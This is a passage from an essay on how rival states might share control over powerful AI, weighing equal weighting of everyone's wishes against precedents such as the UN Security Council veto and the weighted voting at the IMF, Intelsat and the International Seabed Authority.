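The strategic reason also fails to cover everyone Yudkowsky wants to include. Arbital excludes animals and the dead partly because they cannot protest or withdraw their support. Young children and isolated tribes cannot either, yet the scheme counts them. Arbital's main reason for including them is that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, though it adds that their relatives might object and that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary. A small country with no chips is in much the same position as those tribes. The other countries could go ahead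 without it, so its claim to a seat rests mostly on morality.

One of Arbital's safeguards gives up part of this equality. Suppose the AI's sponsors fear that 90% of people, even with improved wishes, would happily create and enslave artificial people. The sponsors and other contributors could then have a single vote to accept or reject the result, weighted by contribution and based on their own improved wishes. If they rejected it, the AI would start again without the wishes of anyone who would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If they rejected the second result, the AI would shut down. A treaty that combined equal votes with a veto for the leading states would have a similar structure and a similar weakness, since those states could use the veto to protect their position. Arbital tries to prevent this by removing strategic motives from the contributors' wishes, but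 no treaty can do that to a government.

### Whether rivals would settle on equality

A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to find it the obvious choice. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, although many other places would have been just as good.

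In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI researchers debate such matters, argued that equal weight for every living human is the strongest Schelling point for control of a powerful AI. He thinks people include others in the arrangement because they need their cooperation, which he treats as a separate matter from moral status. He fears that more complicated weights would make the parties more likely to race for the technology instead of agreeing. He considers any reasonable set of weights so much better than a race that he would not quibble over the details. He also expects outsiders to want to check the AI's instructions, which is easier if the instructions are simple.

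Habryka's opponent expected a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, to negotiate an ad hoc division in their own favour. He knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by weighting everyone in the world equally, and pointed out that most democracies do not work that way internally. He found the division he predicted unattractive and was not defending it. Habryka was partly explaining which option he would support, so both could be right.

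Habryka's argument works only if equality stands out to the people who hold power and they prefer it to the risks of haggling. A commenter on Arbital's page casts doubt on the first condition, listing several rival rules and saying that none seems an especially strong Schelling point. The rules include equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, weight by present influence, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and weight for future generations. Governments already use another candidate, one vote per state, in the United Nations General Assembly. If they looked for a familiar form of equality, they would probably find that one first, and a citizen of India would be no better off.

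The second condition depends on how much a small share is worth. Suppose a leading state expects 70% of the influence over the future from an ad hoc deal, but only 4% if influence follows population. Suppose also that a failed deal is worth nothing and that the equal rule never fails. If the value of influence is proportional to its size, 4% is worth about 6% as much as 70%, so the state should prefer the ad hoc deal unless it thinks the chance of failure is above 94%. If its leaders mainly want their people to have long and comfortable lives, a small share of a much richer world might be worth 90% as much as a large one. They would then prefer the equal rule if the chance of failure were just over 10%.

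The commenter on Arbital's page raises the same issue. Rapid growth might satisfy people who want good lives for themselves, but many also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes conflict however rich everyone becomes. The commenter suggests that the natural way to prevent a fight is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. This applies the realist's condition about outside options to individuals. It sets a minimum level of influence for investors, researchers and regulators, but leaves open how to divide the rest.

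Habryka's opponent also has to show that powerful parties could agree on an ad hoc division in time. Estimates of China's share of world compute range from 5% to 18%, and the figures change every quarter. With three or more parties, bargaining theory may allow almost any division. Negotiators would therefore need a simple rule to end the argument, and equality is one of the few that do not depend on disputed measurements. Parity between the United States and China is another, and it seems more likely to occur to their negotiators.

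How long a decision will last also matters. The essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends that AI developers leave the long-term future to a suitable decision process instead of steering it themselves, with no rush once the acute danger has passed. Arbital likewise presents coherent extrapolated volition as something rivals could agree on now and carry out later. A treaty could first give the leading states vetoes over temporary training limits, then give every person equal weight in any permanent decision. Those states would give up less at the start, but they might be strong enough to refuse equality by the time it was due. Weaker states would need to keep some leverage until then, such as control over chip-making equipment.

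## The Security Council veto as a test case

Governments gave the strongest states vetoes when they founded the United Nations (UN) in 1945. Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can only make recommendations on peace and security. Sanctions and the use of force are decided by the 15-member Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block a decision alone. The UN's eighty-year record can be used to test the realist claim that strong states join an agreement, and keep to it, only if it gives them a say that matches their leverage.

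### How five states obtained the veto

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted the plan for the UN at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, between August and October 1944. They disagreed about what the veto should cover. The Soviet delegation wanted the great powers to be able to stop the Council from even discussing a subject. The British thought that no state should vote on a dispute it was a party to.

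The American, British and Soviet leaders reached a compromise on the veto at Yalta in February 1945. Under the "Yalta formula", permanent members could veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones, so none of them could keep a subject off the agenda. A party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council recommended a peaceful settlement, but a permanent member could still veto sanctions or force against itself.

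Delegates from 50 countries then met in San Francisco to agree on the UN's founding treaty, the Charter. The veto was one of the most hotly debated topics there, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report. Some states said that it violated sovereign equality, the legal principle that states have equal standing. Some also warned that naming permanent members in the Charter would make it hard for the UN to adapt when power shifted. The sponsoring governments answered that nobody could expect them to accept a duty to act in so serious a matter because of a decision they had not agreed to. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would have to add, "We tore up the Charter!", and he then tore up his own copy.

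In bargaining terms, Connally was threatening the other delegates with the disagreement point, a world without the UN. The threat was believable. Harry Truman, then the US president, later wrote that the Senate would have rejected any arrangement without a veto. Most small states preferred a Charter with a veto to no Charter, so they accepted the veto.

The great powers may not have needed everything they got. The Soviet Union had demanded a veto over discussion, but it dropped the demand and joined anyway. Nobody found out whether the five permanent members would also have accepted a veto limited to sanctions and force. That veto would have satisfied the sponsors' argument, because a recommendation to settle a dispute peacefully doesn't oblige anyone to fight.

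### The text of the Charter

Article 23 of the UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 27 gives every member one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes, while all other decisions need nine that include the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. In practice, only a vote against counts as a veto, so a permanent member can let a decision pass by abstaining.

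All 15 members have the same voting weight, but their voting power is unequal. Suppose every member votes yes or no at random. The other 14 members can then vote in 16,384 different ways. An elected member's vote changes the result in 84 of these, the cases where all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members vote yes. A permanent member's vote changes the result in 848, the cases where the other four permanent members and at least four elected members vote yes. This gives a permanent member about ten times the voting power of an elected one.

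The elected members have some protection too, because any seven of them can block a decision by withholding their votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, reports that the permanent members insisted on the veto and everyone else on the supermajority requirement.

Article 108 of the UN Charter protects the veto from reform. Two-thirds of the General Assembly must adopt any amendment, and two-thirds of the member states (129 of 193) must ratify it, including all five permanent members. An amendment with 192 ratifications would still fail if the missing one were China's. A permanent member can let an ordinary Council decision pass by abstaining, but it can block an amendment simply by not ratifying.

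All five permanent members ratified a UN Charter amendment that took effect in 1965 and raised the number of elected Security Council members from six to ten but left the veto intact. Article 23 of the Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members, although the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991.

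### Participation

Realists often compare the UN with the League of Nations, its predecessor between the world wars. The United States never joined the League. Japan and Germany gave notice in 1933 that they were leaving, and Italy did so in 1937. The League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland. Of the seven great powers of the time, only Britain and France were members throughout. By contrast, no permanent member of the Security Council has left the UN.

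The comparison supports the realists less than it seems to, because the great powers already had a veto in the League. Most decisions of the League's Council required unanimity, so any member could block them, and by 1936 the Council had 15 members. The Charter let only the strong states keep the veto. The American Senate rejected membership in the League even though the United States would have had a permanent seat with a veto, so a veto is not enough to bring a strong state in.

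Still, an exception to the League's unanimity rule explains some of the departures. When the League reported on a dispute, the parties' votes did not count. In February 1933 its Assembly used this exception to adopt a report rejecting Japan's claims in Manchuria. Japan voted against the report and gave notice the next month. Italy left after the League imposed sanctions on it for invading Ethiopia. These cases support a narrower version of the realist claim, that a strong state may leave an institution that tries to judge or punish it. The Charter removed that reason for leaving, because the Council cannot impose penalties on a permanent member without its consent.

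Two more recent cases support the same conclusion. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, admitted Palestine over the objections of the United States, which had one vote there and no veto. The United States stopped paying its contributions and left at the end of 2018, partly over what it considered bias against Israel. When Palestine applied for full membership of the UN itself in 2024, the United States vetoed the application and stayed in the UN. But it had rejoined UNESCO in 2023, although Palestine was still a member.

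Strong states without a veto have also stayed in the UN. India has nuclear weapons and the world's largest population, and Japan had the second-largest economy for decades. Both have long wanted permanent seats, but neither has left the UN over not having one. They may give up little by staying, since the Council has never tried to impose limits on either country like those an AI treaty would impose on leading developers.

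### Enforcement

In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and the Council recommended that UN members help the South. It could do this only because the Soviet Union, North Korea's ally, was boycotting the Council. The Soviets objected that the Nationalists, who had lost the Chinese civil war and fled to Taiwan, still held China's seat. Soviet delegates returned in August and resumed using their veto.

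The Council came closer to its founders' hopes in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It imposed sanctions within days, and in November it authorised force by 12 votes to 2. The Soviet Union, which had supplied many of Iraq's weapons, voted in favour, and China abstained. Iraq was a strong regional power, but no permanent member was willing to protect it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows the limit of this power. The day after the invasion began, eleven members voted for a draft resolution deploring Russia's aggression, but Russia vetoed it. In September it also vetoed a draft condemning the referendums it had organised in Ukrainian regions. Although Russia had broken the Charter's most basic rule, the Council could not make recommendations, let alone impose sanctions.

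Permanent members can extend this protection to their friends. Between 2011 and 2025 Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria, whose government it was supporting in a civil war, and China joined ten of those vetoes. France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981. But the protection is not always complete. The same three states let the Council impose an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, which according to Security Council Report was one of only two sanctions regimes the Council created during the Cold War. The other was against Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe.

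### Who uses the veto

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. Adding those of September and October 2026 gives the following totals:

| Permanent member | Vetoes to 30 October 2026 | On applications to join the UN | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 158 | 51 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
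| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 323 | 60 | 91 |

Other lists give slightly different totals, partly because some also count votes on single paragraphs. The Soviet Union sometimes vetoed the same membership applicant several times, so *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) leaves out vetoes on membership. On the totals above, this narrows the gap between the Soviet Union and Russia combined and the United States from 64 vetoes to 20.

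Permanent members use the veto when they expect to lose a vote. Until 1965 most UN members leaned towards the West, so the United States could defeat proposals it disliked without a veto, while the Soviet Union cast many. Decolonisation then brought in dozens of new members with different views, and the United States cast its first veto in March 1970. From then on it used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. A leading AI state that expected to win most votes might therefore care little about a veto at first, then rely on it heavily once the membership changed.

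Vetoes stopped only ten drafts in the 1990s, but they have since become more common. Permanent members cast 47 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. Most recent vetoes concern a few conflicts in which a permanent member is fighting or supports one side. Of the 58 draft resolutions that Sievers and Daws list as vetoed between 2000 and September 2025, 41 were about Israel and its neighbours, Syria or Ukraine.

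France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama. China has used its veto more often over time, but according to Security Council Report, it cast all 15 of its vetoes between 2007 and 2025 together with Russia.

Even a complete count of vetoes would understate the veto's effect, because members often drop or weaken a proposal when they expect a veto. Diplomats call this a "pocket veto". Security Council Report says that veto threats helped prevent meaningful action on mass killings in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. These threats seldom appear in written records, so nobody knows how many there have been.

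### When nothing passes

A veto has the same effect as the Council making no decision. On Ukraine, that meant the Council took no action against Russia. But some Council measures expire unless renewed, so a veto can also end an existing measure.

This happened in Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed in 1975. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes two votes on 30 October 2026, the day before the mandate of the UN's peacekeeping mission there expired. The United States proposed to close the mission the following April, replace it with a political one and endorse Moroccan sovereignty. Russia vetoed this, then proposed to extend the existing mission for a year. Its draft received three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. Both drafts would have kept the peacekeepers in place for at least six months.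 Because neither passed, the mandate lapsed, which ended the mission's 35-year presence.

The sanctions on Iran had the opposite default. When Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, the Council lifted its sanctions but added a "snapback" clause. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had broken it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so members that supported Iran could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked the clause in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September over Russian and Chinese objections.

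A year later, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts that checked whether states were applying the sanctions (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The vote was 11 to 2, with two abstentions. The sanctions remain in force because they have no expiry date, but the experts' mandate had one, which made it easier to block. An AI treaty could have the same problem if its limits were permanent but its inspectors needed regular reappointment.

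### Accountability and reform

The General Assembly has tried to work around the veto since the Korean War. Its "Uniting for Peace" resolution of November 1950 lets it take up a threat to peace when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. Nine members of the Council can refer a case to the Assembly, and no veto applies because the referral is procedural. A majority of UN members can also call an emergency session. The Assembly can recommend action, including the use of force, by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot order members to act.

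The Council referred the war in Ukraine to the Assembly in this way in February 2022, its first such referral since 1982. The Assembly deplored Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5. It later recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, set up in 2023. These were real results, but Russia continued the war.

The Suez crisis of 1956 came closer to showing restraint of permanent members. After Israel attacked Egypt, Britain and France vetoed calls for a halt to the fighting and then attacked Egypt themselves. The General Assembly met in emergency session, called for a ceasefire and created a UN force to replace the invaders. Britain and France withdrew, but the United States had also been refusing to help Britain defend the pound until it did so. Two permanent members gave way despite their vetoes, probably more because of a stronger state's leverage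 than because of the Assembly's votes.

A newer rule makes each veto more visible. Since April 2022 the president of the Assembly has had to call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the subject. Permanent members do not have to explain their vetoes there, though up to the end of 2025 all who had cast one chose to speak. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports on the debate of 1 October, at which China defended its vote and the European Union's delegate said that no state should stop the Council from working properly. The experts' mandate remained unrenewed. Vetoes did not become rarer at first, and in 2024 they stopped seven drafts, the most since 1986. There might have been more vetoes without the debates.

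Voluntary promises have a similar weakness. Security Council Report counts 130 member states that support a code of conduct against blocking credible action on genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. France and the United Kingdom are among them, but they had already stopped using the veto. China, Russia and the United States have not signed.

The Charter also contains a binding rule, agreed at Yalta, that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement. States followed it eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990, and abstentions under the rule have been extremely rare since 1960. When Russia voted on its own annexation of Crimea in 2014, no other Council member objected that it should have abstained. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may not have wanted anyone to question their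 own votes. The rule failed largely because the states it was meant to restrain had to enforce it against each other.

Reform of the veto is not close. The General Assembly has held negotiations on reforming the Security Council since 2009, and in 2024 world leaders promised to intensify efforts to agree on the veto's future. In March 2026 Security Council Report judged that a Charter amendment was unlikely any time soon because all five permanent members would have to ratify it. Some reformers now look to the Assembly instead. After the Assembly debated the Western Sahara veto on 10 and 11 November, Gaston argued in *Beyond the Veto* that it could use its own powers to preserve the functions of peace missions that the Council can no longer agree to keep.

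### Peace among the great powers

Defenders of the veto can claim that it has a benefit that outweighs all these failures, since no two permanent members have fought a major war directly against each other since 1945. Chinese and American troops did fight in Korea, but the government in Beijing had no seat at the time.

The veto could have helped prevent war by stopping the Council from ordering its members to fight a great power. When Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, a Council without the veto might have voted for sanctions or force against the Soviet Union and turned a regional crisis into a world war. This is a good reason to prefer a UN with a veto to the same UN without one, but it does not show that the UN made war less likely than having no Security Council at all.

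Nuclear weapons are a strong rival explanation. Delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb six weeks later. The veto and the bomb have coexisted ever since, so their effects are very hard to separate. Other possible explanations include the two superpowers' alliances, growing trade and memories of the Second World War. The American and Soviet leaders settled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the most dangerous moment of the period, through direct messages and private contacts. Their governments used the Council mainly to argue in public.

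Post-war history can't be compared with a version in which the Security Council had no veto. India and Pakistan offer a little evidence, since both have nuclear weapons and neither has a veto. They have fought since acquiring the weapons, but have stopped short of all-out war. Nuclear deterrence may therefore be able to limit a war between rivals without a veto, though two countries are far too few to settle the question.

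### Acting without the Council

A veto can stop the Council from approving an action, but countries may still act without its approval. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo without asking the Council for authorisation, because it expected a Russian and possibly a Chinese veto. The political scientist Erik Voeten argued in 2001 that the option of acting without the Council affects what the Council agrees to. Other members may accept a resolution they dislike because the alternative is a superpower acting without them.

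Suppose the Council is deciding how far to intervene in a civil war, on a scale from 0 to 10. One permanent member wants 10 and another wants 2. If nobody can act without the Council, the reluctant member should veto anything above 4, because it would prefer no intervention. Suppose instead that the eager member could intervene with its allies at level 8. The reluctant member should accept anything below 8. If the Council's approval is worth 2 points to the eager member, that member should accept anything above 6. The two should therefore settle somewhere between 6 and 8, even though their vetoes have not changed.

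States with equal vetoes can therefore have very unequal influence. A leading AI state that could profitably continue developing AI alone would have more influence over a treaty's terms than a state with the same veto and no data centres.

The eager member in this example could act alone, but it wants approval, partly because approval can bring allies, money and the use of bases. Ian Hurd, another political scientist, emphasises legitimacy, the belief that an institution has a right to be obeyed. In Hurd's account, much of the Council's influence depends on this belief, and the long debates at San Francisco helped to create it. The smaller states could not remove the veto, but they could argue against it before accepting it.

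If Hurd is right, the permanent members stay partly because their seats let them grant or refuse an approval that other states value. Weaker states then have some leverage, since they can stop treating that approval as valuable. The veto would also be only part of the reason the permanent members stay, and using it too selfishly could make their seats less valuable.

### Staying in and being bound

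The veto produced an institution that all five great powers joined and none has left. They have a permanent place to negotiate, and the Council can act with great force when none of them objects. In return, the other members gave up any power to make the Council act against the five or those they protect. The five stayed because membership was worth more to them than leaving. But a state can stay without being bound by the rules, in the sense of being made to do something it would otherwise have refused to do. Russia, for example, has remained a member throughout its war in Ukraine.

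The Council can still do useful work on these terms, because many wars involve neither a permanent member nor a close ally of one. An AI agreement that exempted the United States and China would have much less left to do, because it would leave out most of the world's AI compute and nearly all the most capable systems. Such an agreement must both include the strongest states and restrain them, and the Security Council's record is good evidence only about membership.

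To get both, an agreement could separate two powers that the Council's veto combines. A leading state could veto new rules, such as a stricter limit on AI training, but not a finding that it had broken a rule it had already accepted. Penalties agreed in advance would then follow automatically, as sanctions did under the snapback clause. A state that intends to comply would risk little except a false accusation by inspectors.

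That risk could still keep the leader out. In the earlier example of a race, the leader needed at least 1.08 from an agreement. Suppose a treaty is worth 1.15 to it, and a false accusation would reduce that value by 0.5. If the chance of a false accusation is 10%, the leader expects 1.10 and joins. If the chance is 20%, it expects 1.05 and stays out. Accurate inspection could therefore help bring powerful states into an agreement, as realists say the veto does.

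Automatic penalties would also need someone able to carry them out. Britain gave way over Suez because it depended on the United States for money, and no country has comparable leverage over the United States in AI. The closest equivalents are China's ability to resume its own race and the ability of suppliers, if they were willing, to withhold chips and chip-making machines.

The snapback clause applied to Iran, which had no veto to give up. The World Trade Organization, before the United States disabled its appeals body, is a better precedent for strong states accepting automatic rulings against themselves.

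## Weighted votes at the IMF, Intelsat and the Seabed Authority

Weighted voting lies between the veto and one state, one vote. Members that contribute or trade more get more votes, and whether a strong state can block a decision alone depends on how large a majority the decision needs. Realists should expect weighted voting to work well, because it can match each member's votes to its leverage.

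### How common weighted voting is

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the original voting rules of 266 organisations that governments founded between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought's summary of their data, about 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% required unanimity and 20% used weighted voting.

Weighted votes are most common where a few members supply something the others cannot replace. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, the probability of weighted voting is 76 percentage points higher for a bank or fund and 30 points higher for an organisation that regulates a commodity. Having a great power among the founders raises it by only 8 points. The probability of choosing unanimity is 48 points higher for security organisations.

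This gives the realists partial support, since founders seem to weight votes when they need particular members' money or goods. But a limit on AI training would be a security agreement, and founders of security organisations have more often given every member a veto. The data also cover only founders' choices, not whether the organisations worked.

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) see a trade-off between the difficulty of reaching decisions and the losses that a majority can impose on the members it outvotes. If a treaty council needs nine votes in ten to lower a training limit, few members will face a limit they oppose, but the council may take years to respond to a new danger. Posner and Sykes find every major voting system unsatisfactory. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one.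 Members with the most at stake would tend to buy the most votes, although under an AI agreement the richest states could still outspend those in the greatest danger.

Many organisations seldom vote. Gould (2016) examines why they increasingly decide by consensus, meaning that nobody formally objects. Blake and Payton argue that the voting rules still matter because everyone knows who would win a vote. At the IMF, for example, a consensus indicates that directors with enough votes to pass a proposal support it.

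### Voting weight and voting power

The Banzhaf index, which takes its name from the American lawyer John Banzhaf, starts from the same count as the Security Council example and converts it into shares of the total. A member is critical to a winning combination if the decision would fail without it. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a decision needs 51:

| Members in favour | Votes | Critical members |
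|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C once each. Their shares of the voting power are therefore 60%, 20% and 20%, so B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote. If the decision needed 52 votes, C would have no power, and A and B would have half each.

The same calculation applies to the earlier example of an AI treaty council with votes by compute. Suppose the United States has 72 of 100 votes, China has 10 and three groups of other countries have 6 each. Their shares of the voting power depend on how many votes a decision needs:

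| Votes needed | United States | China | Each other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 75 | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| 85 | 40% | 30% | 10% |

With a threshold of 75, China's ten votes are worth no more than another group's six, since the United States could reach the threshold with either. With a threshold of 85, the United States needs either China and one other group, or all three other groups. China's negotiators might therefore gain more by raising the threshold than by arguing over how to count chips.

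The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but real alliances make some combinations more likely than others. If the three other groups always voted with the United States, China's 30% would give it no influence over the outcome.

### The IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are short of foreign currency. Each member has a quota, based partly on the size of its economy, which determines how much it pays in, how much it can normally borrow and how many votes it gets in addition to its basic votes. The IMF fixes basic votes at 5.502% of all votes and divides them equally among members. Each member gets about 1,450, which is nearly all of the 1,480 votes that the Pacific island state of Nauru has.

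The United States has 16.49% of the votes on the IMF's Board of Governors, where all 191 members sit, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026). Japan has 6.14% and China 6.08%. Most decisions need half the votes, but some important ones need 85%. The other 190 members have 83.51% between them, so the United States can block these decisions alone, and no other member can.

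A higher threshold has protected this veto. The IMF's founding treaty required 80% of the votes to change quotas (US Statutes at Large), while the current text requires 85% (Department of Justice Canada). Under the old threshold, the United States would now need allies to block a change.

Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index for every threshold from 50% to 87%. At 50%, the United States has 23.26% of the voting power, well above its share of the votes. At 85%, it has only 2.90%, the same as Japan, China and Germany, even though it is the only member with a veto. The index counts the cases in which losing a member would defeat a proposal. Few combinations of members reach 85%, and most that do have few votes to spare, so losing any large member would defeat the proposal. At a high threshold, the index is a poor guide to who can block a decision, because it does not show that the United States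 can block alone while Japan needs allies with nearly 9% of the votes.

Voting power comes closest to voting weight at a threshold of 58% or 59%. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the power. But only about 26% of possible combinations of members could then pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority. In an AI council that gave the United States 72% of the votes, a threshold of 58% would not help, because the United States could reach it alone.

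Some IMF decisions need a double majority. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* explains that a treaty amendment needs approval from three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. Any 77 of the 191 members can therefore block an amendment, however few votes they have. Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) describes how parts of a 2010 package to give countries such as Brazil and China more say needed this double majority. Those parts took effect only after the US Congress approved them in December 2015.

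O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe a recurring dispute between rich states, which demand more power because they contribute more, and poor states, which appeal to sovereign equality. A double majority gives each side some protection. The Council of the European Union uses one for most laws, which usually need the support of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population.

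Nearly every state has joined the IMF, though weighted votes may have had little influence on their decisions. For most members, being able to borrow in a crisis is reason enough to join. The Soviet Union took part in the 1944 founding conference and could have had the third-largest quota, but it never joined. China has remained a member although it has slightly fewer votes than Japan, whose economy is now much smaller.

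The IMF pays out many loans in stages and can stop if a borrower breaks the conditions, which also explains borrowers' compliance more simply than votes do. It cannot put this pressure on the United States, which does not depend on its loans. The IMF's record therefore supports the view that a strong state will help fund an organisation whose main decisions it can block. It is much weaker evidence on whether extra votes would persuade that state to accept limits on itself.

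### Intelsat

Intelsat began in 1964 as an international organisation to run a worldwide communications satellite system. According to Forethought, the United States could have built such a system alone, but gave up some control in return for the good publicity of an international project. It also had a practical reason to want partners, since an international call needs a ground station at both ends, and foreign telephone authorities controlled the other end.

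Intelsat's interim agreements weighted votes by telephone traffic and gave the United States 61%. New members could receive at most 17% of the total, and existing members' shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6%. Comsat, an American company, managed the system.

The partners still had some protection. Without unanimity, a decision on an important matter such as the budget or satellite design needed the American vote plus another 12.5%. Australia, Canada and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least one European partner. After 60 days, however, 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions, including contracts and launches, so Western Europe could delay a launch but not prevent it.

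Permanent rules, the "definitive agreements", replaced this arrangement in 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and created an assembly in which each state had one vote. An international board took over management. It could make substantive decisions with two-thirds of the weighted votes or with the support of all but three of its governors. Because of this second route, the United States could block a proposal only if at least three other governors also withheld their support.

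The interim agreements fit the realist account well, because the strongest state joined on terms that gave it the largest say. The definitive agreements fit it less well, because the United States gave up its majority and stayed until Intelsat became a private company in 2001, even though it could still have built its own system.

Other changes may explain why the United States accepted less control. The 1964 rules were explicitly temporary, so it needed its partners' consent to a permanent arrangement. By then a worldwide network existed, which made leaving harder, and other countries' growing traffic would have reduced the American share of use anyway. A leading AI state might likewise accept a dominant vote that expires after several years, but its partners would then need something to bargain with, as Intelsat's partners had with their telephone markets.

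The choice of measure also affected who joined. The Soviet Union had its own rockets and satellites but little international telephone traffic, so the formula would have given it very few votes. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A formula based on chips could similarly give too few votes to a state that had few chips but could still build dangerous systems.

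Compliance was incomplete. The definitive agreements required members to consult Intelsat before they used a separate international system that might cause Intelsat serious economic harm. In 1984 President Reagan decided that separate systems were in the American national interest, and the first private competitor, PanAmSat, launched a satellite in 1988. The United States went through the consultations, so the rules influenced how it acted but did not stop it from supporting separate systems. The stakes were mostly commercial, not military.

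Strong states sometimes accept voting weights that have little to do with leverage. ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor, allocates votes according to contributions, giving the European Union about 45.6% and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States about 9.1% each. The United States and China probably accept these shares partly because the budget, new members and amendments all require unanimity, so neither can be outvoted on those questions.

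### The Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for it in 1982, but the United States refused to sign. The American delegation complained that the Authority did not give a proportionate voice to the nations its decisions would affect most (Wolfrum, *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, 1995). By July 1994 the convention had 61 ratifications, all but one from developing countries (European Commission, *Communication from the Commission to the Council*, 1994).

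Governments then changed the rules to bring in the industrial states. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) kept one vote for each member of the Authority's 36-seat Council but sorted most of the members into four chambers. Substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority if the Council cannot reach consensus, and they fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them:

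| Chamber | Seats | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Developing countries | 6, plus those with regional seats | About 11 |

The last figure is a US government estimate from the time. Eighteen members hold regional seats, and the ones that are not developing countries belong to no chamber.

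The agreement also reserved a seat among the consumers for the United States, as the state with the largest economy when the convention came into force. Wolfrum compares this to permanent membership of the Security Council, because later economic changes cannot affect who holds the seat. But the seat carries no veto, so the United States would need two other consumers to join it in blocking a decision.

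Plans to explore or mine an area have the opposite default. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Two of the four investors can therefore block a rejection. This rule protects mining companies from political delay, but if an AI treaty used it to approve large training runs, two developers could protect each other's riskiest projects.

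Bräuninger's *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work* shows that no set of weights can reproduce the chamber rule. Suppose two consumers and two investors support a proposal, along with everyone outside those two chambers. It passes, because only half of each chamber opposes it. A second proposal passes in the same way with the support of the other two consumers and the other two investors. If one consumer from the first group of supporters trades places with one investor from the second, both proposals fail, because the first now has only one consumer in favour and the second only one investor. Under weighted voting, the swap would leave the two groups' combined weight unchanged, so at least one of them would still reach the threshold.

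Bräuninger argues that chambers work best when a few groups have lasting and distinct conflicts and an agreement needs all of them to function. In Bräuninger's model of the Seabed Authority Council's decisions from 1996 to 2002, the chamber rule was more likely than simple voting to produce stable results that the essential states supported. But the model relied on positions that governments had taken in the 1970s, so it tests the logic of the rule more than the Authority's actual record.

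AI developers, chip suppliers and countries exposed to the risks might form three such groups. The wording of the voting rule would matter, especially in a small group. If the United States and China were the only members of the developers' group, each would have a veto under a rule that a majority must approve a decision. Neither could block a decision alone if the rule required only that a majority not oppose it. The groups would also need careful definitions. Wolfrum points out that the seabed agreement did not say whether a large consumer's 2% share of the world total referred to any one mineral or to an average of them all.

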